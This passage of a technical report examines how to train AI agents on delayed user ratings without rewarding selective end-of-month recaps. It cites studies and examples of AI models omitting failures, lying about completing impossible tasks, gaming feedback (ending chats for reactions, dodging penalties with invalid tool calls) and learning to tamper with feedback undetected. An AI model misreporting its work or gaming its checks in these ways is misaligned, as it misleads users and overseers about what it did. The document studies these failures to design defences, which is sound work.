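| Effect | The bakery paid $200 too little | Small |
| Current state | Not corrected | Being handled |
| Decision for the owner | Whether to bill the difference | None given |
| Evidence | Log entry 412 and the current rate sheet | None given |

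The event list determines which failures need an entry and how serious they are. If the agent graded its own failures, it could avoid the disclosure rule by calling them minor. The dates on the list also show which events the agent couldn't have known about.

### What agents can answer and what they report

CTXGAP, a study of coding agents, provides the most detailed evidence on what a disclosure needs to contain. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reader could learn about an agent's work from its reports alone. They used 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. In each task, the agent investigated the problem, wrote a fix, tested it and assessed the remaining risks, reporting to the user after each stage.

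A language model then listed facts from the full record of the work and graded their importance. Level 3 facts could change the user's instructions or judgment, level 2 facts helped explain progress, and level 1 facts were trivial. The model wrote questions about the level 2 and 3 facts. The researchers dropped the few questions that a reader could fully answer from the task description or couldn't answer at all from the full record. This left 4,799 questions.

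| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent, from its own session | 93.6% |
| A reader with the full record | 92.7% |
| A reader with everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| A reader with all of the agent's reports | 52.0% |
| A reader with only the latest report | 23.9% |

The difference between the full record and the reports was 40.7 percentage points (95% interval 37.3 to 43.8). It was still 34.8 points at the end of the 30 tasks in which the agent had fixed the problem, even though the agent had been asked about remaining risks in the last instruction. The agents could answer most questions about their work, but a user has to know what to ask.

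Reports conveyed failures especially poorly. On questions about failures, readers of the reports scored 82 percentage points below the agent itself, so they got at most 18%. On questions about progress, they scored 39 points below it. The researchers didn't match failures with successes of similar importance, so this result doesn't measure the disclosure gap defined earlier. They also counted abandoned attempts as failures, and a user may not need to know about those. In one case, the agent put the original files back to run a comparison, its script crashed before any tests ran, and it restored its changes from a backup. Its reports gave only the results of the later, successful run.

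Other omissions were more serious. One agent discovered that, on websites with certain custom user accounts, changing a password and then visiting from a second device could cause a server error instead of logging the user out. Its reports didn't explain this risk. Two language models separately judged which of 200 questions would matter to a supervisor. On the questions both models considered relevant, the difference between the full record and the reports was 36 points.

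Omissions also accumulated. The reports failed to convey an average of 9.4 facts per task after the first stage and 22.3 by the fourth, about 19 of which came from earlier stages. A rule that covers only new failures would allow a monthly recap to leave out most of the month's problems.

All the readers in CTXGAP were language models. One model, HY4-preview, did the coding, wrote the questions, answered them as the reader and did much of the grading. When DeepSeek-v4-flash took over everything except the coding, the difference was 39.8 points, so the result doesn't depend on using HY4-preview to measure it. Two people also graded a sample of the answers, and their grades gave a similar difference. But nobody tested how much human readers would learn from the reports. The study also involved no ratings, so it can't show that training taught the agents to omit anything.

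### Why a bare mention isn't enough

Many of the facts that readers missed were in the reports, but with too little detail. Two people examined 195 of these facts. They separately estimated that 55% and 59% of the lost information came from facts that the report mentioned without enough support, and 42% and 34% from facts that it never mentioned. One report, for example, said that the agent had tested its fix with a fake database program, but didn't name the two scripts the agent had written or explain what each one tested. A supervisor might not need that detail, so some of these gaps matter more than others.

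Xu and colleagues then took 99 of the facts with too little detail and added a related mention to each report. Readers' scores changed by −0.2 points (95% interval −2.7 to 2.5). When the researchers added evidence from the log instead, scores were 18.9 points higher than with the bare mention. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers could see the correct answer when they selected the evidence. Without the 11 cases in which the evidence shared much of the answer's wording, the gain was 13.8 points.

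This supports requiring the agent to state the effect and current state of each failure in an invoicing recap. "There was a problem with the bakery's invoice" would satisfy a rule that required only a mention, but the owner wouldn't know that the bakery had underpaid.

The researchers also compared several kinds of extra summary on tasks set aside for testing. The "targeted" summaries concentrated on failures, facts, progress and the state of the computer, the categories where earlier reports had lost the most information. In the table, "hidden facts" are facts a reader couldn't work out from the original reports.

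| What the reader received | Hidden facts recovered | Score on all questions | Median length added, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 1.7% | 51.2% | – |
| With an ordinary summary | 3.1% | 51.8% | 1,573 |
| With a targeted summary of similar length | 11.0% | 56.4% | 1,461 |
| With a summary in a fixed format | 28.1% | 59.7% | 3,184 |
| With a longer targeted summary | 60.2% | 68.6% | 5,694 |

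Asking for another ordinary summary barely helped. The fixed format and the longer targeted summary helped much more, but they also gave readers more text.

Another test kept the total length roughly the same by replacing the original reports with new ones written from the full record. Scores rose from 67.2% to 75.5% with an ordinary rewrite and to 75.7% with a targeted one. Targeting made no detectable difference when length was held roughly constant. A developer could use such a rewrite instead of the agent's own recap, but would first have to remove the agent's comments from the record.

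These results suggest that the failures section should have no length limit. If the agent has only 200 words for a month with ten failures, it has to shorten the entries until they resemble bare mentions.

### Why users may not punish silence

Economic theory suggests that a disclosure rule might be unnecessary. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) argued that when a seller can prove the quality of a product, a buyer should treat silence as bad news.

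Suppose an assistant's work over a month is equally likely to deserve a rating of 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10, and the assistant can prove which rating it deserves. If the owner gives silent assistants the average, 8, those that deserve 9 or 10 do better by disclosing. The remaining silent assistants then deserve 7 on average, so those that deserve 8 disclose too. That lowers the average to 6.5, so those that deserve 7 also disclose. Only an assistant that deserves a 6 has no reason to disclose, so the owner can safely give any silent assistant a 6.

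The argument holds only if disclosure is free, claims can be verified, and the owner is sceptical enough and knows that the assistant has the information. The last condition fails for the four undercharged invoices, because an assistant that doesn't mention them may not have noticed them.

Jin, Luca and Martin tested this last condition in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One participant saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it to another, who had to guess it. The guesser earned more for a more accurate guess, while the first participant earned more for a higher one. Participants tended to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones. Many guessers weren't sceptical enough about silence and guessed too high, especially without repeated feedback. A business owner may get even less feedback than these guessers, since an omitted failure can stay hidden for months.

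In the invoicing month, an owner who counted every unmentioned job as a failure would give the recap with 12 successes a 3.0, while other owners would give it 8.9. Its average rating would still be higher than the 7.5 for a complete recap unless at least about 24% of owners were that sceptical. The rating software could help by adding a line to the recap, such as "28 of the 40 jobs are not mentioned above."

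### How large the penalty has to be

If users don't punish omission, the developer can do it by auditing recaps and subtracting points from the reward. Let *G* be the rating points that the agent gains by omitting failures, *a* the share of recaps that auditors check, and *d* the share of omissions that an audit catches. Omission stops paying on average when the penalty is larger than

*G* / (*a* × *d*)

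In the invoicing month, *G* is 8.9 − 7.5 = 1.4 points. If auditors check 10% of recaps and catch 80% of the omissions in those they check, the penalty has to exceed 1.4 / (0.1 × 0.8) = 17.5 points, which is more than the whole ten-point scale. If they check every recap, the penalty only has to exceed 1.75 points.

A training reward doesn't have to stay within the user's rating scale, so a developer could impose a 17.5-point penalty. But a rare, large penalty makes the training signal erratic. Suppose a training batch contains 16 recaps that omit failures, and the audits have an 8% chance of catching each one. There is a 26% chance that the audits catch none of them, and the update then rewards omission. If the largest possible penalty is to cut the rating from 8.9 to zero, the auditors have to check about 20% of recaps.

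A flat penalty also gives the agent no reason to disclose the other nine failures once it has omitted one. It's better to penalize each omission, and to penalize severe ones more. Each of the four undercharges the agent omits raises the owner's rating by roughly 0.2 points. With 10% of recaps audited, a penalty of about 3 points per omitted undercharge would be enough to outweigh that gain.

Audits will sometimes flag a complete recap, either because the event list includes a failure that didn't happen or because the matching program misses a disclosure (see "Measuring what recaps leave out"). If *f* is the share of complete recaps that an audit wrongly flags, the penalty has to exceed *G* / (*a* × (*d* − *f*)).

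| Complete recaps wrongly accused | Penalty if auditors check 10% | Penalty if they check all | Average cost to an honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.5 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 10% | 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 28 | 2.8 | 0.84 |

The average penalty for an honest agent, shown in the last column, is the same whether auditors check a tenth of the recaps or all of them, because each penalty must be larger when there are fewer audits. It falls only if auditors make fewer false accusations or catch more omissions in the recaps they check.

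False accusations also become more likely in months with more failures. If the matching program overlooks 2% of genuine disclosures, a recap that discloses ten failures has an 18% chance of at least one false accusation. Training would then penalise honest recaps of bad months. A person should therefore check every accusation before the penalty reaches the training algorithm. It is probably most practical for a program to audit every recap and for people to review only the ones it flags.

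The required penalty also varies by user. If owners remember all six failures they knew about, omission gains the agent only about 0.3 points, and the penalty needed at a 10% audit rate falls to about 3.5. If the penalty is set for the average user, an agent that can tell which owners forget more could still profit by omitting failures from their recaps. The developer should therefore set the penalty for the users whose ratings the recap influences most.

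### How the rule can backfire

An agent can avoid disclosing failures without breaking a disclosure rule by not checking for them. Suppose the assistant could recalculate every invoice before writing its recap. If it does, it finds the four undercharges and must disclose them, and the owner rates it 7.5. If it skips the recalculation, it can honestly report only the other six failures and get an 8.3. A rule that covers only failures the agent has noticed therefore rewards it for not looking. The rule should name the checks the agent has to run, and the auditor should use the log to confirm that it ran them. Skipping a check should lower the agent's reward by at least as much as disclosing the failures it would probably have found.

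The agent can also bury a serious failure among trivial ones. A recap might list 30 formatting errors and mention, in the nineteenth entry, that one customer received another customer's hours. The recap discloses every failure, but the owner may never reach the important one.

People do exploit complexity in this way. In *Complex Disclosure*, another experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, participants had to report a number truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose a complicated report more than half the time, and they benefited because readers made systematic mistakes. The disclosure rule should therefore require the agent to sort failures by severity and combine the minor ones.

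Relabelling is harder to prevent. For example, the assistant might describe a failed delivery as "awaiting confirmation". Requiring it to state the amount, the cause and the current state makes this more difficult. The auditor should treat any label that is inconsistent with the log as a false claim.

Auditors can also change the result by redefining a failure. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a switch to a stricter definition of deception in an impossible coding task, after which the measured rate of covert actions fell from 57% to 2.1%. The new definition may well have been better, but a developer who changed definitions during training could mistake the resulting drop for an improvement in honesty. It is safer to set the definition before training and regrade old recaps if it has to change.

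Finally, the penalty may lead an agent to report failures that never happened. The auditor should count these as false claims too. Otherwise, the owner might spend an afternoon correcting invoices that were already right.

### Rewarding honesty separately from the work

Penalties have to be large because disclosure lowers the agent's rating. Another approach is to collect the disclosure where it can't affect the rating and reward it only for honesty.

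OpenAI researchers tested a version of this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After the model gave its main answer, they asked it for a separate "confession" that listed what it was supposed to do, assessed whether it had done each part, and noted anything uncertain. A judge scored the confession only on its honesty, and this score had no effect on the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated could therefore keep any reward it gained by cheating and earn more by admitting it.

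The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 in this way and tested it on situations that tend to produce made-up facts, broken instructions, scheming and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task). When the model lied or hid a shortcoming in its main answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made these confessions modestly more honest. Averaged over the tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a percentage of all cases, not just of those in which the model broke its instructions.

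The method depends on honesty being the easiest way to earn the confession reward. If the judge can't tell whether a confession is complete, the model could learn to write plausible but incomplete ones. Confessions also can't reveal mistakes the model doesn't recognise.

For delayed ratings, the auditor could score the assistant's disclosure against the event list and withhold the disclosure from the owner until after the rating. *G* in the penalty formula would then be zero, so even a small reward for disclosing could be enough. In the pilot by Feng and colleagues, shielding admissions from the task reward increased disclosure, which supports the principle.

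However, the assistant can disclose a failure to the auditor and still omit it from the recap that the owner reads before rating. The developer would also have to replace or withhold the recap, or keep its influence out of the reward (see "Turning the ratings into a training signal"). Severe failures still have to reach the owner immediately.

### Training agents to admit what they can't do

A developer can also give the agent tasks it can't complete and reward it directly for admitting failure. As with a planted defect, the developer knows in advance what the agent should report, so the reward doesn't depend on a user noticing the failure.

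OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes this kind of training. An earlier model, o3, sometimes claimed to have completed tasks that it hadn't. To train the reasoning version of GPT-5, OpenAI created coding tasks with obstacles that the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access. OpenAI also disabled tools or made them return errors, and deleted essential information from users' requests. The model earned a reward for admitting that it couldn't complete the task.

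| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with obstacles | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about missing images | 87% | 9% |

GPT-5 did better on 10 of the 11 kinds of coding obstacle. But these three tests closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a separate set of questions that a model should decline to answer as posed, the share correctly declined rose only from 44% to 53%. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this training.

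In conversations representative of ordinary use, an automated monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. OpenAI estimated from a separate set of labelled conversations that 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and that the monitor found 84% of the deceptive cases. Even after the training, roughly one GPT-5 response in 50 was probably deceptive, though some of these cases were minor.

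OpenAI has continued to check for these behaviours. For its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it had the new model rewrite the last reply in recent conversations and labelled the results automatically. It also tracked two deceptive behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1: asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. A developer who trains on a fixed list of failures should likewise expect to find some that the list doesn't cover.

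The improvement hasn't held on every test. In a later evaluation by Apollo, GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a different test, of whether models stay within their limits when they get stuck on difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. The test didn't measure whether the models told the user that they had failed.

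Learning to admit that a task is impossible also may not teach an agent to admit that it stopped early. All the reviews in OverclaimBench were feasible, but Smyth and colleagues counted 219 of 300 runs in which the three GPT-5.6 models left files unread, and the models disclosed this in only 14. A developer training the invoicing assistant should therefore include some jobs it can't complete because a timesheet is missing, and some it can complete but might abandon partway through because there are hundreds of invoices to check.

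## Turning the ratings into a training signal

Subtracting the average effect of the agent's recaps from every rating before training doesn't remove the incentive to omit failures. Suppose a developer finds that the recaps raise ratings by 0.6 points on average and subtracts 0.6 from each rating. For the same work in the invoicing month, an owner who reads the selective recap gives 8.9 and an owner who reads the complete one gives 7.5. After the subtraction the scores are 8.3 and 6.9, so the selective recap still earns 1.4 points more.

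The correction fails because training responds to differences between scores, not their level. In policy-gradient algorithms, a common family of training methods, each score multiplies a push towards the words that came before it. Adding the same number to every score leaves the average push unchanged because the probabilities of all possible words must sum to one, so the extra pushes towards some words cancel the extra pushes towards others. Developers often subtract the average score to make training less noisy without changing the average push.

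In principle, the developer could subtract each recap's own lift from its rating. The selective recap raises the rating by 0.6 compared with no recap, and the complete one lowers it by 0.8, so both corrected ratings would be 8.3. But the developer would need to know the lift of every recap the agent might write, and training keeps producing new ones. It is easier to collect the owner's rating without a recap, which is also 8.3.

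### Using ratings that the recap can't influence

The developer can train only on ratings from users who saw no recap. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a similar rule for a question-answering system that might manipulate its readers. Occasionally, a random draw hides the system's answer from everyone, and an automatic process later compares the answer with what happened. The reward is *I* × *R*, where *R* measures accuracy and *I* is 1 when the draw hides the answer and 0 otherwise. The system gains nothing by influencing readers, because it gets no reward when anyone reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) depicts this as two copies of the world, one with readers and one without, where the reward comes only from the copy without readers.

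The drawback is that the agent can train only on ratings given without a recap. If a fifth of users rate without one, the other four fifths of the ratings can't be used. Users without a recap also know less. For example, an owner who remembers successes and failures equally well would, without a recap, rate the invoicing month 8.3 and the better month, with 38 successes and 2 known failures, 9.5. That difference is 1.2 points, compared with 2.0 if the owner had complete information. If individual ratings vary equally in both cases, it takes about three ratings without a recap to distinguish the months as reliably as one rating with complete information. If the owner remembers every known failure, the difference without a recap is 1.9, and the disadvantage almost disappears.

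Training on ratings given after an independent recap avoids much of this waste, because every user can receive such a recap. It also reduces the reward for not disclosing failures during the month, since the recap includes them anyway. But it works only if the agent can't influence the recap through its notes and the event list is reasonably complete. A developer who can't meet those conditions should use ratings without a recap.

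### Withholding credit from the recap's text

The developer can also exclude the recap's words from the update, so that a high rating makes the work before the recap more probable but not the recap. This is easy because a policy-gradient update is a sum with one term for each word, and the program can set the recap's terms to zero.

If users still read the agent's recap before rating, this isn't enough, because the recap depends on what the agent wrote earlier, and that writing still receives credit. Suppose the agent's recaps include 80% of the failures it describes plainly in its working notes, but only 30% of those it describes as "resolved". At first it describes 10% of failures as "resolved", so its recaps include 75% of all failures. Describing failures this way leads to more flattering recaps and higher ratings, so training makes it more common. Once the agent describes 70% of failures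 as "resolved", its recaps include only 45%, even though the way it turns notes into recaps hasn't changed.

Training on an agent's other messages can also change its recaps, because the same parameters produce both. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that when a model that reasons in writing before it answers is trained to give safe-looking answers, it can also start to make its reasoning look safe. Developers had hoped to keep the reasoning honest by judging only the answer. Similarly, an agent rewarded for cheerful messages during the month might write more cheerful recaps.

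Withholding credit is still useful when the rating doesn't depend on the recap. It stops low ratings from penalising honest recaps of bad months, the side effect that Feng and colleagues found in their puzzle experiments.

### Scoring the recap against the event list

None of these methods trains the agent to write a good recap. If its recaps were selective before training, they may well stay selective. The developer therefore needs a separate reward for the recap, based on the event list.

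The reward has to discourage both omitting failures and inventing them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) addresses the same problem in training a model to find an agent's mistakes. Its reward multiplies the share of wrong steps that the model flags by the share of correct steps that it doesn't flag. For a recap, the developer can multiply the disclosure rate for failures by the share of successful jobs that the recap doesn't call failures.

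| Recap of 30 successes and 10 failures | Successes not called failures | Failures disclosed | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports no failures | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Calls every job a failure | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Reports 6 failures | 100% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Reports all 10, plus 3 that didn't happen | 90% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Averaging the two rates would give a score of 0.5 to an agent that called every job a success, while multiplying them gives it zero. But if the agent writes several recaps of the same month and none mentions a failure, the product is zero for all of them, so the scores don't show which is better. The researchers addressed this problem by giving the product a weight of 0.7 and adding 0.3 for a correct verdict on the whole attempt. For recaps, the 0.3 could reward correct totals, which would also give the agent a reason to count its successes.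 For a month without failures, the developer can replace the product with a check that the recap reports none.

Agents can also exploit a reward like this. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques that resembled human ones. When the reward counted only the human points covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A later reward also measured precision, but after long training the model started repeating identical critiques, and its reward rose while its final judgments got worse. A recap scorer should therefore count each event only once and reject vague statements that could match several failures.

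### An algorithm that combines them

1. The agent does the month's work and writes a recap without knowing who will read it. The surrounding software keeps the log.
2. The software randomly assigns each user to rate after an independent recap (80%), after no recap (10%) or after the agent's recap (10%). All users hear about severe failures immediately.
3. Each user rates the work on a date fixed in advance, then receives the agent's recap and the full list of failures.
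4. For users who read an independent recap, the work reward is the rating minus that group's average.
5. The model writes several more recaps from the same log. An auditor scores each one against the event list, and the recap reward is its score minus the average for that log.
6. The program updates the model with both rewards, each applied only to its own part of the text.

If *R* is the rating, *q* the recap's score, and *R̄* and *q̄* the averages, the change in the model's parameters is proportional to

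(*R* − *R̄*) × Σ_work ∇log π + λ × (*q* − *q̄*) × Σ_recap ∇log π

Here ∇log π is the direction that makes a word more probable, the sums run over the words of the work and of the recap, and λ is the weight on the recap reward.

| Data | What it updates | Other use |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings after an independent recap | The work | – |
| Ratings without a recap | Nothing | Baseline for the recap lift |
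| Ratings after the agent's recap | Nothing | Shows whether the agent's recaps still inflate ratings |
| Scores against the event list | The recap | – |

Suppose the owner rates the month 7.5 against an average of 8.0, and the recap scores 0.9 against an average of 0.6 for other recaps of the same log. The update then makes that month's work less probable and its honest recap more probable, which a single rating for the whole episode couldn't do.

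The recap's score shouldn't be used to train how the agent does the work, because the agent could then raise the score by choosing jobs that are easy to describe. A penalty for skipping required checks belongs in the work reward instead, because skipping them is a fault in the work. Training on the recap can still change the work because the two share parameters, so the developer has to keep auditing checkpoints or use a separate model to write recaps.

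User ratings are useful even when a developer has a good event list, because the list captures only what somebody thought to define as success or failure. An invoice, for example, can be correct in every field and still annoy a customer. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that what users want from open-ended tasks is too varied and underspecified for a learned reward model to capture precisely, so it treats users as the judges. The case for ratings is much weaker if the work consists only of tasks that software can check.

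### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, developed a theory of how to train an agent that can interfere with its own feedback. Their solution is to ask for feedback on an action that the agent didn't necessarily take:

1. In state *s*, the agent draws an action *a* from its policy and carries it out.
2. It draws another action *k*, the query, from the same policy but independently of *a*.
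3. The user scores *k* by how good it would be overall, including its later consequences. This approval is δ(*s*, *k*). Because *a* may have interfered with the feedback, the training program receives δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*, where *c* depends on the state that *a* led to.
4. The program makes *k* more or less probable according to the score it received.

For example, the agent might choose between a flattering message and a plain one. A clear-headed owner would give the flattering message 5 and the plain one 7, but receiving flattery puts the owner in a mood that adds 4 points to any score. In ordinary training, the flattering message gets 9 and the plain one gets 7, so the agent learns to flatter. With decoupling, the owner scores a message drawn separately from the one the agent sends. If the agent sends each kind half the time, the mood adds an average of 2 points to each score. The flattering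 message then averages 7 and the plain one 9, so training favours the plain one.

Uesato and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the expected update is the same as with untouched feedback. Since *k* and *a* are independent, the interference contributes the average of *c* times the average of ∇log π, and the second average is zero. Subtracting the average recap lift is useless for the same reason. A shift that doesn't depend on the behaviour being scored doesn't change what training favours, whether it comes from the developer or the agent.

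The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The world stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
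| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that gained nothing from it. But most of the improvement over standard training came with the switch to approval. The agent then optimised only its next action, so it had no reason to set up later chances to tamper. The approval scores also came from a network already trained on the task, not from people, and each result averages only two training runs.

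This theory fits delayed ratings poorly for two reasons. The proof assumes that interference shifts the scores of all queries equally, but a selective recap improves the owner's opinion of some jobs and hides the faults in others. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is too strong for many real settings, and that it fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise feedback specifically about themselves. Decoupling also requires users to judge actions that the agent may never have taken. Users wait a month before rating so that they can see what the work led to, but they can't see the results of an invoice the agent never sent.

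*MONA* (2025) relies on the short-sighted part of the approach. Earlier steps get no credit from later rewards, and are instead rewarded according to an overseer's judgment of their long-term value. This would stop a high rating from reinforcing the soft working notes that led to it, but also from reinforcing careful work done three weeks earlier, so a developer who wants to learn from delayed consequences can't adopt it completely.

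Random assignment keeps the useful part of decoupling. The user rates real work with real consequences, but what they read before rating it doesn't depend on the agent's recap.

### Blocking the path through the user's memory

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a causal diagram to consider which routes to a high reward an agent should be allowed to use. For the invoicing assistant, one path to the rating runs from the work through the invoices to what the owner sees and remembers. Another runs from the recap through the owner's memory. Training should reward the agent for its effect through the invoices and ignore its effect through the recap.

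"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The user's memory fits this description. Let *Z* be the delicate part, *a* the action under evaluation and *ā* a default action. The agent normally maximises all the reward that follows from *a*, including any that comes from *a*'s effect on *Z*. Under a path-specific objective, it instead maximises the reward that *a* would bring if *Z* took the value it would have had under *ā*, so it gains nothing by changing *Z*.

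In one example, an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. It gets 1 point for taking the long way and 10 for the short way, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent trained on the path-specific objective, with the person's position as *Z*, takes the long way, but it takes the short way if the person falls in by accident. Similarly, an agent trained on no-recap ratings would have no reason to use its recap to make the owner forget failures, but it would still benefit when the owner forgot them on their own.

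To block the path, the developer has to know what the owner would have remembered without the agent's recap. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy default policy, applying a rule for how the delicate state normally changes, or freezing it at its current value. Freezing works badly here, because an owner whose memory stopped on the 1st of the month couldn't judge the work at all. Random assignment is better than any simulation because it produces the default memory in real people, who get either no recap or an independent one, depending on their group.

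The developer also needs a correct diagram, in which only the arrow from the recap to the owner's memory is off limits. Restricting all of that memory would also block the legitimate path, because the owner learns about good work partly by remembering its results.

Messages sent during the month are much harder to deal with. An email about the bakery's undercharge changes what the owner remembers and lets the owner send a corrected invoice, which changes the results. To isolate the effect through results, an experimenter would need an owner who acted on the email but remembers the month as if the email had never arrived. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone generally can't identify path-specific effects over more than one time step. The end-of-month recap avoids this problem because the work is already finished, so replacing the recap changes what the owner knows but not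 the invoices.

Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour. When Farquhar and colleagues removed the incentive to change users' preferences in a simulated news service, preferences still drifted, though more slowly. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users came to like whatever they saw. An agent with no incentive to omit failures may still omit them out of habit, so the algorithm blocks the recap's effect on the rating and also scores the recap itself.

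### Fewer, noisier and older ratings

Suppose 10,000 users receive a rating form each month and 40% answer. Under the combined algorithm, the developer trains the agent on about 3,200 of the 4,000 ratings. If it instead trained only on no-recap ratings from a fifth of users, it would have 800 ratings, which by the earlier calculation could be worth as little as 270 well-informed ones.

Feedback from real users is scarce and noisy even without these restrictions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They tested each version on a million prompts, yet a 9.7% increase in the reaction rate was only just statistically significant (p = 0.034).

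Delay makes the data old as well as scarce. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on users' responses. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor can release a new version every five hours, partly so that each version learns from its own behaviour. They warn that learning from an older version's behaviour would be harder and more likely to push habits past the point where they help. At one release every five hours, 144 versions could pass before a month's ratings arrived, so a developer using monthly ratings would have to update much less often. They also expect agents to work for longer without supervision, which would bring less frequent feedback on complete outcomes.

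The recap reward has none of these problems. The developer can calculate it as soon as the event list is ready, because it doesn't require a user or a follow-up rating. The model can also write many recaps of the same log.

### Where the pressure can move

Once the recap stops affecting ratings, training may favour other ways of raising them. The most obvious is to write reassuring messages during the work, which the random assignment doesn't affect. An agent that reports every success immediately and saves its failures for the end of the month can shape the owner's opinion before any recap appears.

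An agent may also influence when users give feedback. Han and colleagues found that people often left a Love reaction as they ended a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. After training, the chatbot started ending conversations unnecessarily. The share of its messages with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when the reactions had a weight of 0.1 in training, and to 2.8% at a weight of 0.3. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. If closing a job triggers the rating form, an agent could learn to close jobs right after a success. The software should therefore send the form on a fixed date.

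Some work may never be rated. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since these examples never brought a negative reward. After Cursor started counting them as failures, it found that Composer was also putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The invoicing assistant could similarly leave difficult jobs unfinished or hand them back to the owner.

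| Where the pressure can move | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Messages during the work | Their disclosure gap, and the delay before the agent reports a failure | Failures reach the user later than successes |
| Timing of the rating | Days between the work and the form, and quality of work by week | Jobs close early, or the best work comes just before the form |
| Choice of rated work | Share of jobs that crash, stay open or go back to the user | Difficult jobs disappear from the ratings |
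| Notes that reach the recap's writer | The independent recap with and without the agent's comments | Flattering comments remove failures |
| The recap score | Length, repetition, false failures, and what readers can answer | The score rises but readers learn no more |

The developer can't list every channel in advance, so it should also compare ratings with the audited work. If ratings after an independent recap rise from 7.5 to 8.1 while the share of correct invoices stays at 75%, something other than invoice accuracy has raised them. The cause may be good, such as politer emails, but the developer should identify it before training further.

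### When to stop

Overall success can rise even as one kind of failure becomes more common. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) describes training an agent to control a simulated robot by writing code. In rounds 11 to 20, fewer than 5 in 100 test episodes ended in a program error. From round 21, errors surged to 63 to 69 per 100. Overall success kept rising until round 26, so only a separate count of each kind of failure revealed the problem early. Success later fell from 40 to 34. Attempts that succeeded despite repeated errors had earned positive rewards, which reinforced the errors along with the success. A monthly rating could similarly reinforce failures in a month that went well overall.

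Such faults can spread quickly. In *Maco-RL* (2026), an agent received the maximum reward at step 93 of training for an attempt in which the software had rejected 90 malformed tool calls. Two steps later, the software rejected calls in all 256 attempts at that kind of task. The researchers went back to the model saved at step 70, added a penalty of 0.1 for each error, and resumed training, which then stayed stable through step 270. They also gave no credit for claimed actions that had no observable effect.

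A developer should therefore set limits before training begins and save checkpoints often. It makes sense to pause training when the agent discloses fewer severe failures, when it reports failures later, or when ratings rise but the work doesn't improve. The developer can then run a second audit to check whether the change lasts, because an earlier spike in *EmbodyAgent*'s errors disappeared without intervention. If the change lasts, the developer should return to a checkpoint from before it began and fix the reward.

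Giving the ratings less weight may be enough to fix the problem. At a weight of 0.1, Han and colleagues saw no obvious gaming. Love reactions rose by 9.7%, and the model's helpfulness score fell by 4%. At 0.3, reactions rose by 28%, but the gaming was obvious and the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

At least one measure used to decide when to stop training should stay out of the reward. In the apple-collecting experiment, the tampering detector caught all tampering by an ordinary agent. When Uesato and colleagues added the detector's verdict to the reward, the agent learned to move the blocks in small steps and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. For recaps, people could check a sample by hand and use the results only to decide whether to continue training.
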